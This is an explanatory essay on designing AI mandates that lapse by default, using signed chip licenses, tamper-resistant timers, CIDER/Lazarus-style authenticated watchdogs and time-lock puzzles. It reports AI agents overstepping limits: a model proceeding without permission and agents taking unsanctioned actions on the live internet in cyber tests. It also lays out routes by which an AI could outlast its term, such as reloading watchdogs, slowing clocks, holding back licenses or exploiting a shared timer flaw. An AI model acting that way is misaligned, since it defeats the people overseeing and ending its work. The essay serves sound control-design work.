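# Cryptographic and hardware mechanisms that make an AI's mandate expire

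## What it means for an AI's mandate to lapse by default

An AI system's mandate is the set of powers that people have given it for a stated purpose and term. The mandate lapses by default if it ends unless someone renews it, without anyone having to order the system to stop. People often grant power to other people for a fixed term, as when a parliament gives ministers emergency powers for six months. When a human office-holder's term runs out, colleagues stop taking orders and courts back them up. With an AI system, engineers can also build the end of the term into the machinery, so that the mandate lapses by default.

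Cryptography and hardware offer several ways to make an AI's mandate expire, including timers, puzzles that take a long time to solve, keys that operators can erase, and chips that stop working without a new license. These mechanisms are attractive because they might work regardless of the AI system's goals. Whether they do depends on what expires and on who or what would have to cooperate.

### An invented case

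Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of balancing a national electricity grid for five years. The system runs on 100,000 specialised chips in a handful of data centres. Each chip works only while it holds a license, a signed message that lets it run for 30 days. Seven people, the renewers, hold shares of the key used to issue new licenses. A fixed number of them, the quorum, must act together for a renewal to be valid.

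Over five years each chip goes through about 61 licenses, and the whole fleet through about 6.1 million. If the renewers do nothing, the chips stop. Nobody has to find the chips, reach them or rely on the software running on them to comply. The renewers can also end the mandate early at any of about sixty renewal dates, which they couldn't do with a single five-year license. But at each of those dates, a clerical error or a broken link could switch off a system that everyone still wants.

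### Four things that can expire

"The mandate has ended" can describe four different events, and they need not happen on the same day.

Legal authority is the right to give orders that others must follow. A statute or contract can end it on a set date without any engineering. But a legal term binds people and institutions, and the grid's control computers do not check whether the AI still has legal authority before they open a breaker. If only the legal authority expires, the AI keeps dispatching power stations until someone notices and intervenes.

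Credentials are the passwords, keys and certificates that the grid's control computers use to recognise a command as the AI's. Engineers can give them an expiry date, after which the computers refuse the AI's commands. The AI can then no longer control the grid, but it keeps running and retains its stored data and any other accounts it has acquired.

A model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training, often hundreds of billions of them. Operators can encrypt the stored weights and arrange to lose the key at the end of the term, so that nobody can load the model from that copy afterward. An unencrypted copy made earlier still works, and so does the copy already in the chips' memory.

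That leaves computing power. When the 100,000 chips stop, no model runs on them, no matter who holds the passwords or the weights. But a copy of the model on other chips, outside the licensing scheme, would keep running.

An expiry that covers only one of these can leave the AI with much of its power. For the grid, the sensible design aligns all four dates. Cryptography and hardware can enforce three of them. The fourth, legal authority, still matters because it permits and requires the renewers and the data centre staff to let the others run out.

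### Lapse and revocation

A power that lapses by default ends unless it is renewed, whereas revocation requires an act, such as a stop signal or a cancelled password, that must reach its target to work. In *Apoptotic Robotics* (2011), the computer scientist Roy Sterritt draws this contrast using apoptosis, the self-destruct program in animal cells. Constant chemical "stay alive" signals hold the program off, and when they stop, the cell takes itself apart in an orderly way. Sterritt wants computer systems, from software agents to robots, to work the same way. He calls this "strong" apoptotic computing, or death by default, because the system shuts down unless stay-alive signals keep arriving. "Weak" apoptotic computing is death on command. He finds that most of the other researchers who had borrowed the term had built the weak kind.

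Sterritt's case for the strong kind rests on two examples. In one, a software agent carrying password updates ends up in a hostile network, and its owners' self-destruct command never reaches it. In the other, a robot that adapts its behaviour learns to ignore the trigger. Neither example involves malice on the machine's part, and a story that Sterritt takes from earlier work on mobile agents involves no fault at all. A university retired a server and, a few years later, gave its old name to a new machine. The new machine began to receive mail, much of it three years old, that relays across the internet had been holding until the name came back. If the mail had instead been forgotten software agents with valid credentials and instructions to upgrade part of a network, nobody would have thought to revoke them, and an outdated order could have brought the network down.

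When an AI's mandate lapses by default, the AI must stop if it receives no renewal. Under revocation, it may continue until it receives an order to stop, so any communication failure, accidental or deliberate, allows a system that ought to stop to keep running.

This default lets anyone who can block the stay-alive signal shut down a healthy system. In the grid case, an attacker who cut the data centres off from the renewers for a month would shut down the AI without touching the chips. Longer licenses and several independent channels make this harder, but a longer license also lets an unwanted system run for longer. Jamming defeats stop signals too, and in that case the dangerous system stays on. The choice between the two designs therefore depends on which error does more harm, and for some equipment that will be the wrongful stop. Sterritt accepts that death by default is too extreme for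 some circumstances, and he describes a milder measure, quiescence, in which the system goes to sleep. The grid's designers might similarly want chips that fall back to a minimal, pre-approved control program when the license runs out.

Sterritt overstates his case when he holds that only a built-in default death can guarantee safety in cases like his. A robot that can learn to ignore a stop command can also learn to ignore the absence of a stay-alive signal, if the check runs in software the robot can modify. Lapse by default removes the need for a stop message to arrive, but it doesn't prevent this tampering. Sterritt gives the remedy in the same paper, where he discusses robots whose self-monitoring fails or whose learned behaviour turns selfish. He calls for default mechanisms whose trigger lies beyond the "self" and which take effect unless the right credentials arrive from outside.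 He argues by analogy and example and reports no experiment, so the paper supplies a design principle without showing whether anyone can build to it.

### The lease, a working precedent

Engineers had a practical form of lapse by default two decades earlier. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) addressed a problem with shared files. Workstations kept local copies of files from a central server because fetching a file each time was slow. When one user changed a file, the other copies went out of date. The server could require every workstation to give up its copy first, but a crashed or disconnected workstation would never respond, and the change would be blocked forever.

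Their solution was to grant each workstation a lease, which they define as a contract giving its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". A workstation might hold a ten-second lease on a file. During that time, it can use its local copy without asking the server, and the server will not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If the server cannot reach the workstation, it waits for the ten seconds to run out, and the workstation's rights end without any message between them.

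Shorter leases reduce the delay that a dead workstation can cause but require more messages. Gray and Cheriton measured file use on a system called V and modelled this trade-off. For files that only one workstation was using, a ten-second lease gave almost all the benefit of a permanent one. It cut the traffic spent on keeping copies consistent to a tenth of what it would be with no lease, and total load on the server was only 4.5 percent higher than with a lease that never ended.

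Something similar holds for the grid. Renewing 100,000 chips every 30 days means about 3,300 renewals a day, which a computer can handle easily. The attention of the seven people who approve renewals limits the frequency, because they may start to approve out of habit if they must do it every morning.

Gray and Cheriton also worked out how much of a lease its holder can safely use. If the server grants a term t_s, the holder should count on only

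t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

where m_prop is the time a message spends travelling, m_proc is the time a machine needs to send or receive it, and ε is an allowance for disagreement between the two clocks. With ten-second leases and messages that take milliseconds, the deductions are small. With 30-day licenses the message times disappear altogether, and only the clocks matter. If the holder's clock runs slow, Gray and Cheriton note, the holder may go on using a lease that the server regards as expired.

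For them this fault was rare and easy to detect, and their guarantee expressly excludes certain "Byzantine" failures, in which components misbehave in arbitrary ways, including by giving false information. The exclusion was reasonable because a workstation that caches files gains nothing from a slow clock, so they let the workstation check its own lease. If the holder might prefer to keep its rights, a lease that it checks itself expires only if the holder chooses to comply. The grid's chips therefore need a timer that the AI cannot reset.

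### Independence

The property that would make expiry hold against an unwilling system is independence. Let T be the date on which the mandate ends. Let d be the overrun, the longest time the system can keep working after the last renewal was issued. Then:

*A resource is independent of an AI if, for every course of action the AI might follow during the mandate, the resource stops working no later than T + d, unless people other than the AI renew it.*

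For the grid, d is 30 days plus whatever error the chips' timers allow. The AI still runs during the overrun, so its actions in that period also count.

The word "every" makes the definition demanding, because it covers the courses of action that the designers consider absurd as well as those they expect. The AI might work hard, idle, copy files, send false reports or attack the timer. Good behavior in a thousand trials is evidence of what the AI will probably do, so it cannot establish independence. That requires an argument that none of the available actions makes a difference. Such an argument is only as good as its premises, which are usually about physical components that software cannot alter.

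The definition also makes an exception for renewal by other people, so it is still satisfied if the AI persuades the renewers that the grid will collapse without it and they sign to keep the chips running. A critic can fairly reply that expiry is not independent of the AI in the sense that matters most if it depends on people the AI can influence. The narrower definition at least separates the question of whether the AI can keep the chips running by itself from whether it can get people to do so.

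Independence is also a property of a particular resource rather than of the AI as a whole, so the 100,000 chips may have it while a copy of the weights elsewhere does not. It does not limit what the AI does before the end date.

### Three test cases

The first case is an AI that its developers have trained to stop. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company intends its models to behave, requires something close to a mandate for any long task. The model and the user agree on a scope, which covers the permitted sub-goals, the acceptable costs and when the model must ask. "Every scope must include a shutdown timer", and when the timer runs out, the model must stop acting until someone confirms a new scope. Any sub-agents it uses must keep to the same limits. The document also forbids the model from adopting evading shutdown as a goal.

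This has the form of lapse by default, since no one has to order the model to stop. It still fails the test, because the model has to stop itself and could carry on instead. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. The Spec also recommends recording each scope in a structured form, with a field for the latest permitted time, so that the platform can validate and enforce it. If the platform cuts off the model's access at that time, and the model cannot change the platform, the expiry no longer depends on the model's training.

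Evidence from 2026 shows why designers do not take an AI's willingness to stop for granted. In September OpenAI scrapped the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it would push ahead with tasks without asking permission and use outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in an interview in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* that developers want a model that stays within its scope but does not give up when a task becomes difficult. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The institute urged caution in interpreting this result, and OpenAI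 pointed out that nobody had told the agents exactly how they could use their internet access. Findings on the earlier GPT-6 Astra were mixed. OpenAI's safety documentation rated it better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, but it was more prone to unsanctioned attacks in the institute's simulations, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. This evidence does not show that an AI would resist the end of a mandate, but it does show that good conduct varies with the model and the test, which makes it a poor basis for a claim about every possible course of events. IT Brief UK reported that after the July incident the institute was reviewing its tests so that containment would not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits.

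A stop button fails for a different reason: someone has to press it. If it were wired directly to the data centres' main breakers, with no software in between, pressing it would stop the chips whatever the AI wanted. But if the officials are absent, divided or misinformed on the last day of the fifth year, the chips keep running, and no one would press the button on an AI that had kept everyone content. The button is still worth having alongside expiry, because it can stop the system on the third day of a 30-day license, when lapse would take another 27 days.

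A prepaid electricity meter comes closer. The household buys credit, and the supply cuts off when the credit runs out. The cutoff requires no order from the company and does not depend on the household's consent, provided that the meter is sealed and the household cannot create its own credit. But an ordinary meter also fails the test, because it measures consumption rather than time. A household that turns everything off can make ten units of credit last for years. Similarly, an AI on chips with a prepaid allowance of work could run slowly during its mandate and save the remainder for afterwards. The chips would stop eventually, but no one could name the date in advance. To pass, the meter would need a rule that unused credit expires on a fixed day. The seller would also have to refuse to sell to the AI, since an AI with money could otherwise renew itself by buying more credit.

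### The tools, in one renewal

The hardware and cryptographic mechanisms for building such a meter share a few basic tools. A single renewal in the grid case uses all of them.

Each chip contains a small security component with its own memory and timer. The component is trusted hardware, which means the designers assume that software running beside it cannot change its behaviour. The AI's software can send it messages and read its replies but cannot rewrite its program. Near the end of the 30 days, the component generates a nonce, a number for use only once, and sends it to the renewers with the chip's serial number. The nonce has 128 random bits, so the chance of the same number ever recurring is negligible.

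The renewers write a short message authorizing a specific chip to run for 30 more days, in answer to a specific nonce. A computer reduces the message to a hash, a fingerprint of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. Anyone can calculate a message's hash quickly. Changing one character of the message gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find another message with the same hash.

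A quorum of the seven renewers then uses a private key to produce a digital signature on that hash. Only this key can create licenses, and it stays with the renewers. The chips hold a mathematically linked public key, which can only check signatures. An intruder who took apart all 100,000 chips would learn how to recognise a valid license but not how to make one.

When the reply arrives, the security component checks the signature against the public key and compares the nonce with the one it sent. If both are correct, it restarts its 30-day timer. The nonce prevents someone from reusing last month's license, which still has a genuine signature but contains the wrong nonce.

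Encryption protects the weights in the meantime. The encrypted file is useless without its key, a secret that is again typically 256 binary digits (32 bytes) long. Trying every possible key would take about 10^77 attempts, far more than any computer could make. The security component can control access to several terabytes of weights by holding this key and releasing it only while the license is valid.

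All these messages may travel over a network that the AI manages. The AI can read, delay or lose a license, but it cannot alter one without invalidating its signature, and losing one only makes the AI stop sooner. The security component, not the cryptography, keeps time and cuts power, so an AI that could slow the component's timer or bypass its switch would not need to forge anything.

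## Timers that the controlled program cannot reset

Many computers that run unattended contain a watchdog timer, a counter that restarts the machine when it reaches zero. The counter drops by one with every clock tick, and the software has to reload it regularly to prevent a restart. If the software crashes or gets stuck in a loop, it stops reloading the counter and the watchdog restarts the machine. Engineers developed the device for factory control systems, where an electrical surge could flip bits in memory and leave the processor executing nonsense.

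A watchdog timer restarts the machine unless the program it controls keeps postponing the restart. This resembles a mandate that lapses by default, except that the program can keep extending its own time. Stajano and Anderson (2000), in *The Grenade Timer*, describe an operating system that allows a visiting program 20 million clock cycles and sets the watchdog to match. On a simple processor, where every program has the same powers, the visiting program can also write to the counter, and can do so again whenever the count runs low. The watchdog therefore catches programs that fail by accident, but not one written to keep running. If the grid's chips relied on a watchdog, the AI could extend its own mandate by writing a number to a register every few minutes.

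### A counter that nobody can reload

Stajano and Anderson wanted cheap devices to run programs that arrive over a network. Larger processors had a protected mode, which reserves certain powers for the operating system, but most microcontrollers in household equipment at the time did not. Their example is a prepaid electricity meter that also runs a program from the customer's bank to buy more credit when the balance is low. If the bank's program took over the processor, through a bug or on purpose, the meter could no longer cut off the supply when the credit ran out.

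The grenade timer is a small circuit beside the processor. It is named after the hand grenade, which goes off after a set number of seconds even if someone tries to put the pin back. While the counter is idle, the operating system puts a number on the lines called COUNT_VALUE and raises a signal called LOAD to store it. It then raises PULL_PIN, and the count falls with each tick on the CLOCK line. During the countdown, the circuit holds an output called IS_FIZZING at 1 and ignores both LOAD and PULL_PIN. When the count reaches zero, the circuit sends a pulse on BOOM, a wire to the processor's reset pin, and IS_FIZZING returns to 0. The processor restarts in the operating system, which takes control back from the visiting program.

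Another input, FIRE, works only during the countdown and triggers the restart immediately. A visitor that finishes early can use it to hand back the processor. The visitor can therefore shorten its term but not lengthen it. FIRE leaves the count unchanged, so the operating system can read how many ticks remained. The last input, RESET, returns the whole circuit to its starting state, and the processor must not be able to trigger it.

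Stajano and Anderson compare the two timers with two kinds of check on a message. A simple checksum catches random errors, but a forger can adjust the message until the checksum matches. A cryptographic hash catches random errors and also resists this kind of forgery.

The counter is not enough by itself, because a visitor that could overwrite the operating system would be in charge after the restart. Stajano and Anderson suggest keeping the operating system in read-only memory, or having the timer circuit override part of the processor's address lines during the countdown so the visitor can reach only its own page of memory. They thought the circuit would need not many more gates than an ordinary counter. But they report no tests of a working version and admit their method of passing control between the operating system and the visitor is not particularly elegant.

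For the grid, the grenade timer has two drawbacks. Nobody, including the seven renewers, can extend a running countdown, so each renewal would require restarting the chips. The operating system that sets the next countdown is also software on the same machine, so if the AI gained control of it, it could grant itself one term after another. The authority to grant more time has to be kept where the AI's software cannot reach it.

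### A restart that only a signed ticket can postpone

*Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) moved that authority to a distant server. Its system, CIDER, is for owners of many small networked devices, such as a city's traffic lights. If an attacker took over all the lights at once, the owner would normally have to send a technician to each. CIDER lets the owner's central server, the hub, recover them remotely even if the software on them interferes.

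The paper's term for this power is dominance. A hub dominates a device if it can choose any program and force the device to run it within a bounded time. For traffic lights, the bound might be an hour, and the program might be a repaired version of the usual software or a stopgap that makes the lights flash red.

In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues break dominance down into three guarantees:

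1. After any reset, the device starts in CIDER's own boot program, which nobody has altered.
2. The boot program hands control only to software that the hub has approved.
3. The hub can force a reset within a time limit, whatever the software on the device does.

The first guarantee depends on latches, which are protections that software can switch on but only a reset can switch off. Before the boot program hands over control, it latches the storage that holds its own code, so later software can't change it. To provide the second guarantee, the boot program calculates a hash of the installed software and sends it to the hub with a nonce. The hub replies with either a signed approval or an instruction to install a replacement.

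A new component, the authenticated watchdog timer, provides the third guarantee. The boot program starts it with a time limit and the hub's public key, and from then on nothing on the device can stop or restart it until the next reset. To postpone the reset, the device's software obtains a nonce from the timer and sends it to the hub, along with evidence of which software is running. If the hub approves, it returns a signed ticket containing the nonce and a number of extra seconds. The timer checks the nonce and the signature, then adds the seconds. The device's software relays these messages but cannot forge a ticket. The grid's chips renew their licenses through essentially the same exchange.

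With the timer alone, however, a reset would interrupt the AI for only seconds. Its mandate ends because the boot program will not load it again without approval, so the second guarantee matters as much as the third. The hub can also issue a last, short ticket that lets the device reach a convenient stopping point. The software can check how much time it has left and put the equipment into a safe state, which a power grid would need.

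No manufacturer sold an authenticated watchdog timer, so Xu and colleagues built one from a separate microcontroller costing less than three dollars. Two data wires and a reset wire connect it to the main board. Its control program has 200 lines, plus 3,600 lines of cryptographic code that its developers had formally verified, meaning that they had proved mathematically that it meets its specification. They tested the system on three boards:

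| Board | Approximate price | Start-up time without CIDER | Start-up time with CIDER and a valid ticket | Slowdown, one ticket a minute | Slowdown, one ticket every five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBoard Edge | $240 | 0.98 s | 1.25 s | 0.28% | 0.15% |
| Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 | $35, plus a $120 carrier board | 1.25 s | 1.73 s | 0.32% | 0.09% |
| Nucleo-L476RG | $15 | 0.01 s | 4.35 s | 0.64% | 0.16% |

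On the two larger boards, the slowdown's variation between benchmark programs was larger than its average, so it is hard to distinguish from noise. The delay at start-up is clearer, especially on the cheapest board, whose slow processor takes several seconds to do the cryptography. When the hub required new software, start-up took between 16 and 30 seconds. Ordinary operating systems and applications ran normally on all three boards, but the longest of these trials lasted a day, so they provide little evidence about a five-year mandate.

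Building the prototypes also showed how much the guarantees depend on wiring, because a latch protects the boot program only if it opens exactly when the processor restarts. On the HummingBoard, software could reset the storage chip without resetting the processor, which could have lifted the write protection early. The team closed this gap with a locking feature in the storage chip. On the Raspberry Pi board, the protection stayed on even after a reset, so someone had to solder on a wire.

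CIDER's guarantees assume that the hub is secure, the hardware works as specified, no attacker has physical access to the device and nobody can block the network indefinitely. These assumptions are reasonable for traffic lights under remote attack. In the grid case, the hub would have to be outside the network that the AI manages, and the operators would have to control who can enter the data centres and handle the boards.

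### Cheaper versions and a re-examination

*The Lazarus Effect* (2020) adapts CIDER to microcontrollers that cost from a few cents to a few dollars. A separate timer chip would be about as complex as the microcontroller itself, so Lazarus runs the authenticated timer in software, inside a region of the processor that ARM's TrustZone hardware isolates from everything else.

The timer still relies on an ordinary hardware watchdog, and most watchdogs can run for no more than a few minutes. To get a ten-minute term from a one-minute watchdog, Lazarus's trusted software sets a counter to ten and reloads the watchdog once for each count. A 30-day license would take 43,200 one-minute reloads. One advantage is that if the trusted software crashes, the reloading stops and the device restarts within minutes.

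Lazarus also addresses a weakness that CIDER left open. The watchdog on its test chip runs from a clock that stops in the chip's deepest power-saving states, so hostile software could freeze the countdown by selecting one of those states. Lazarus prevents this by routing every request to change the power state through the trusted region, which blocks any that would stop the clock. The prototype, which ran a traffic-light controller and a temperature sensor, used 0.8 percent of its processor time for the scheme when it fetched a ticket every minute, and far less at longer intervals.

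An industry standard also includes a timer of this kind. A trusted platform module, or TPM, is a security chip found in most modern PCs and many servers. Revision 1.59 of the specification for these chips, the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), introduced an authenticated countdown timer. The group describes the timer as a way to regain control of a compromised machine. According to Embedded Computing Design's *TCG Releases iTPM 2.0 Library Specification Revision 1.59*, the timer does this by restarting the platform. Rob Spiger, one of CIDER's authors, spoke for the group as its vice president when it announced the revision.

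The command that sets the timer takes a number of seconds and requires authorization, according to *Class TPM2_ACT_SetTimeout_REQUEST*, a programming documentation page. How well the timer restricts an AI depends on where the operator keeps the authorization. If a program on the same machine can supply it, the AI may be able to as well, which would make the timer no better than an ordinary watchdog. The timer works much like CIDER's if only the renewers can supply the authorization.

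CIDER and Lazarus were both meant to guarantee that the hub could recover a device unconditionally. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann (2024), in *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus*, show that this guarantee is too strong. An attacker can easily make a device unavailable by interfering with the tickets. More seriously, a runtime attack that exploits a potential weakness in the trusted firmware can also make the device unavailable and block its recovery.

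The first problem, a familiar one with lapse by default, is that someone can stop a healthy system by blocking its renewals. This is bad for a grid but does not extend anyone's mandate. The second is that the timer's independence relies on the trusted component. An attacker needs a flaw in that component's code to exploit this, and designers can make one less likely by keeping the code short, verifying it formally and running it on a separate chip with as few connections as possible.

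Al Atiiq and Gehrmann's repaired design uses the same hardware as Lazarus and adds two startup modes. In one, the device checks whether a network fault or an attack on its software caused the interruption. In the other, it runs a minimal application that keeps it usable while the attack lasts. Under a network attack, the repair raised the device's availability from 1.66 percent to 99.95 percent. The higher figure includes time spent in the minimal application, and it measures resistance to the first problem rather than the second. The result still supports giving the grid's chips a minimal control program to fall back on, since most of the harm from a wrongful stop comes from having nothing running.

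### Where a timer gets its time

Each of these timers counts something, and it can be wrong in ways that depend on what it counts.

Most timers count the ticks of a local oscillator, usually a quartz crystal that vibrates at a known rate. An ordinary crystal is typically off by some tens of parts per million. At 50 parts per million, the error over 30 days is about two minutes. The cheaper oscillators inside many microcontrollers have no crystal and can be off by one percent or more. An error of one percent is about seven hours over 30 days. Temperature and age change the rate a little. In principle, an AI that ran the data centre's cooling could alter a crystal's rate by changing its temperature, but it would gain only minutes.

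Stopping or slowing the oscillator would delay the timer much more. Processors routinely lower their clock speed to save power, and a timer driven by the processor's clock would slow down too. This is harmless in Stajano and Anderson's design, because the visiting program slows down equally and gets no extra computation. But a mandate that ends on a set date needs a timer that tracks real time, so the security component should have its own oscillator, which no other software can adjust.

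A component can also get the time from a server over the network. A signature prevents the AI from forging the server's messages, but if the AI manages the network, it can deliver them late. The component's clock then falls behind, and the license lasts longer than it should. Requiring the server to include a fresh nonce in its signed reply mostly prevents this, because the reply cannot be older than the request, and the component can use its own oscillator to reject replies that took too long. The AI can still block every reply, so designers have to decide in advance whether a chip that receives no reply continues on its local oscillator or stops. A time server that jumped a month ahead could also stop all 100,000 chips at once, whereas oscillators tend to fail one at a time.

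Designers can also build a clock that cannot be set back. The Trusted Computing Group's (2014) code for the TPM command that sets the chip's clock rejects any time earlier than the current one. This prevents anyone from setting the clock back to extend a license, but not from slowing the clock.

The last option is to count operations instead of time. False time messages and warm oscillators don't affect the count, but like the prepaid meter, it sets no end date. A designer can add a clock so that the license ends after a fixed number of operations or at a fixed time, whichever comes first. Cryptographers have also built delays out of long computations. These need no trusted clock, but the length of the delay depends on the computer's speed.

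### How long the overrun can last

These errors affect the overrun, and so does the number of unused licenses that the chip has in store.

The worst case comes when the last license reaches the store just as the chip begins an earlier one. The chip then has one full license in use and others waiting, and it can run through them in turn. Each lasts its full length according to the chip's own timer. If the timer runs slow, each takes longer than that in real time. So

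overrun = (stored licenses + 1) × license length × (1 + clock error)

where the clock error is the extra real time that passes for each unit of time on the chip's timer. With two stored 30-day licenses and an error of one percent, the overrun is 3 × 30 × 1.01 = 90.9 days. With no stored licenses it is 30.3 days. In the first case the clock error accounts for less than a day and the stored licenses for 60, so limiting the store does far more to shorten the overrun than buying a better oscillator.

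Operators would want some stored licenses to protect against interruptions. A chip with two stored 30-day licenses can lose contact with the renewers for at least 60 days before it stops. Shorter licenses give the same protection with a smaller overrun. Six stored ten-day licenses also cover at least 60 days, and the overrun falls to 7 × 10 × 1.01 = 70.7 days. However, this requires issuing three times as many licenses.

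Any license that the renewers have signed and the chip has not yet used counts as stored, wherever it is. In CIDER, for example, a device can fetch an approval in advance and keep it for the next reset, to avoid contacting the hub at every start. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that compromised software holding such an approval can survive one more reset after the hub has detected the compromise, and they suggest a shorter timer to compensate. If both the timer and the tickets last a day, the overrun is two days plus clock error.

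The same problem can arise on the grid's network even if the chips store nothing. The AI could hold back a signed license and deliver it when the old one is about to run out, or after the chip has stopped. The designers can limit this by having the security component discard any nonce left unanswered for a day. A held-back license can then add at most about a day, which raises the overrun from 30.3 to about 31.3 days.

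The formula also assumes that the clock error has a limit, but if a timer stops, its error keeps growing. Suppose a chip loses power with 20 days left on its license and spends a year in a warehouse. If its timer also stopped, the chip still has 20 days to run when someone plugs it in, even though the mandate may have ended long before. The timer therefore needs its own battery, or the chip needs a fresh license every time it starts. An approval stored in advance does not solve this if it relies on a nonce instead of a date, as CIDER's does.

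The renewers have to stop signing licenses early enough for any stored on the chips to run out by the time the AI's mandate must end. If the mandate must be over on the last day of the fifth year, and the chips may store two licenses, the last license has to go out 91 days before that. If the renewers keep signing until the final day, the AI could run for another three months.

### A second layer for timers that fail

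The formula gives the overrun for a working timer, but some of the 100,000 timers will be faulty. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an arms-control treaty, offers a precedent for planning around such faults. It addresses landmines scattered from aircraft or artillery, which stay dangerous long after the fighting unless something disables them. It has been in force since December 1998, and the UN's treaty record for the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) lists 106 parties.

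Mines delivered in this way must have both a self-destruct and a self-deactivation mechanism, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The self-destruct mechanism blows up the mine after a set time. The protocol's definition, in a copy at the National Security Archive, requires it to function automatically, so nobody has to send a signal. Self-deactivation, the backup, makes the mine inoperable by irreversibly exhausting a part it needs, such as its battery.

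Under the protocol's technical annex, no more than 10 percent of activated anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the backup, no more than 0.1 percent may still work as mines after 120 days.

The required quality of the backup follows from these figures. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates. With b as the backup's failure rate,

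0.10 × b ≤ 0.001, so b ≤ 0.01

A backup that works 99 times out of 100 is enough to meet the limit of one active mine in 1,000. Having two mechanisms means that neither has to be exceptionally reliable, but the calculation assumes that they do not fail for the same reason. If cold weather or a bad batch of parts disabled both in one percent of mines, ten in 1,000 would stay active, even if the mechanisms otherwise worked perfectly. The required reliability rates are standards for design and construction, and they do not show how mines perform in the field.

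At the treaty's rates, 10,000 of the grid's 100,000 chips could still be running after the first deadline and 100 after the second. A hundred advanced chips could be enough to run a copy of a large model, so the grid needs lower failure rates. If the main timer failed once in 1,000 times and an independent backup once in 100, one chip would still be running on average. The backup might be a second timer from a different manufacturer, with its own oscillator and its own switch on the power supply.

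Unlike a mine, however, an AI could look for flaws in its own timer. Accidental faults affect a few devices, but an attacker who finds a flaw in one chip can use it on every chip of the same design. Xu and colleagues make the same point about large fleets of nearly identical devices. The failure rate for accidents therefore doesn't apply to attacks. If the main timer and the backup share the flawed code, both could fail on all 100,000 chips at once.

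## Time-lock puzzles and secrets that open after a delay

A time-lock puzzle is an encrypted secret that anyone can open, but only after a long chain of computations done one after another. It therefore gives someone a new power after a delay, but it cannot end an AI's mandate on a set date, because it cannot take away a power the AI already has.

*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes a homeowner who gives the lender a series of encrypted digital payments, with one becoming readable at the start of each month. If the grid's chips accepted licenses signed in advance, the renewers could similarly give the AI all 61 at the outset, each encrypted until its month began. The AI would receive its power one month at a time, but the renewers could no longer withhold any of it because they would have granted the whole five years on the first day.

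A delayed secret can still help people end a mandate if it gives them something they need to do so, such as a key that stops the chips or a password that only the AI had until then. Its usefulness depends partly on how accurately people can set the delay.

### A chain of squarings

According to the online survey *Time-lock encryption*, Timothy May raised on the Cypherpunks mailing list in 1993 the problem of encrypting a file until a future date. Rivest and colleagues wanted a computation in which every step needs the result of the step before, so that extra computers don't help. They rejected encrypting the message with a short key that a computer would find in roughly the desired time by trying every possibility. Searchers can divide the keys among themselves, so a thousand computers finish a thousand times sooner, and a lucky searcher may find the right key on the first day.

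Their choice was repeated squaring modulo n, which means that after each squaring the solver divides by a fixed number n and keeps only the remainder. To lock a message for T seconds, the sender takes five steps:

1. She chooses two large random prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them to get n = pq. She also calculates φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1), which she keeps secret.
2. She estimates S, the number of squarings modulo n that the solver's computer can do per second, and sets the number of squarings at t = TS.
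3. She encrypts the message with a random key K, long enough that nobody can find it by trial.
4. She picks a starting number a, calculates b = a^(2^t) mod n, and masks the key by adding b to it, so that C_K = K + b (mod n).
5. She publishes n, a, t, C_K and the encrypted message, and erases everything else, including p and q.

The solver squares a, takes the remainder, and repeats this with each result until it has done t squarings. The final remainder is b. Subtracting b from C_K gives K, which decrypts the message.

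The sender knows φ(n), so she can make a five-year puzzle without spending five years on the same squarings. By Euler's theorem, a^φ(n) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, as long as a and n share no factor greater than 1. She can therefore replace the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder, e = 2^t mod φ(n), and calculate b = a^e mod n directly.

Small numbers make this easier to follow. With p = 11 and q = 23, n is 253 and φ(n) is 10 × 22 = 220. If a = 2 and t = 10, the solver's squarings run

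4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71

The third result is 3 because 16 squared is 256, which is 3 more than 253. The sender instead divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 220, which leaves a remainder of 144, and calculates 2^144 mod 253 = 71. If her key is 100, she publishes 171, and the solver subtracts 71 to recover the key.

The shortcut saves almost nothing with ten squarings. But the number of multiplications it takes depends mainly on the length of the modulus n and hardly at all on the number of squarings. With a 2,048-bit modulus, the sender needs a few thousand multiplications even if the solver needs 80 trillion.

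### Steps and days

The sender sets the exact number of squarings, but the number of days they take also depends on S, the sender's guess at how fast the solver's computer is. Rivest and colleagues acknowledged this but thought the error would be manageable, because extra computers don't help the solver and, they believed, the fastest single machine at an intelligence agency in 1996 was only a small factor faster than a consumer's.

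The delay also begins only when someone starts computing. If nobody starts on a ten-year puzzle for five years, it opens about 15 years after it was made, or slightly sooner if computers have improved. One machine has to work on it the whole time, so Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles might best suit delays of under a month.

A single arithmetic error can ruin a long computation. An undetected error in year 3 of a 35-year computation could waste the remaining 32 years. *Time-lock encryption* quotes Rivest's advice, which he credits to Shamir, for catching such errors. The solver picks a small prime number c, about 50 bits long, and does all the squarings modulo c × n instead of n. Because c is prime and the solver knows it, the solver can use the sender's shortcut modulo c to check the result so far at any time.

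### The 35-year puzzle

In April 1999, Rivest set a public puzzle, LCS35, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Its solution would open a time capsule, and Rivest meant it to take 35 years. The Register (2019) reported that the puzzle used a starting number of 2, a 616-digit modulus and t = 79,685,186,856,218.

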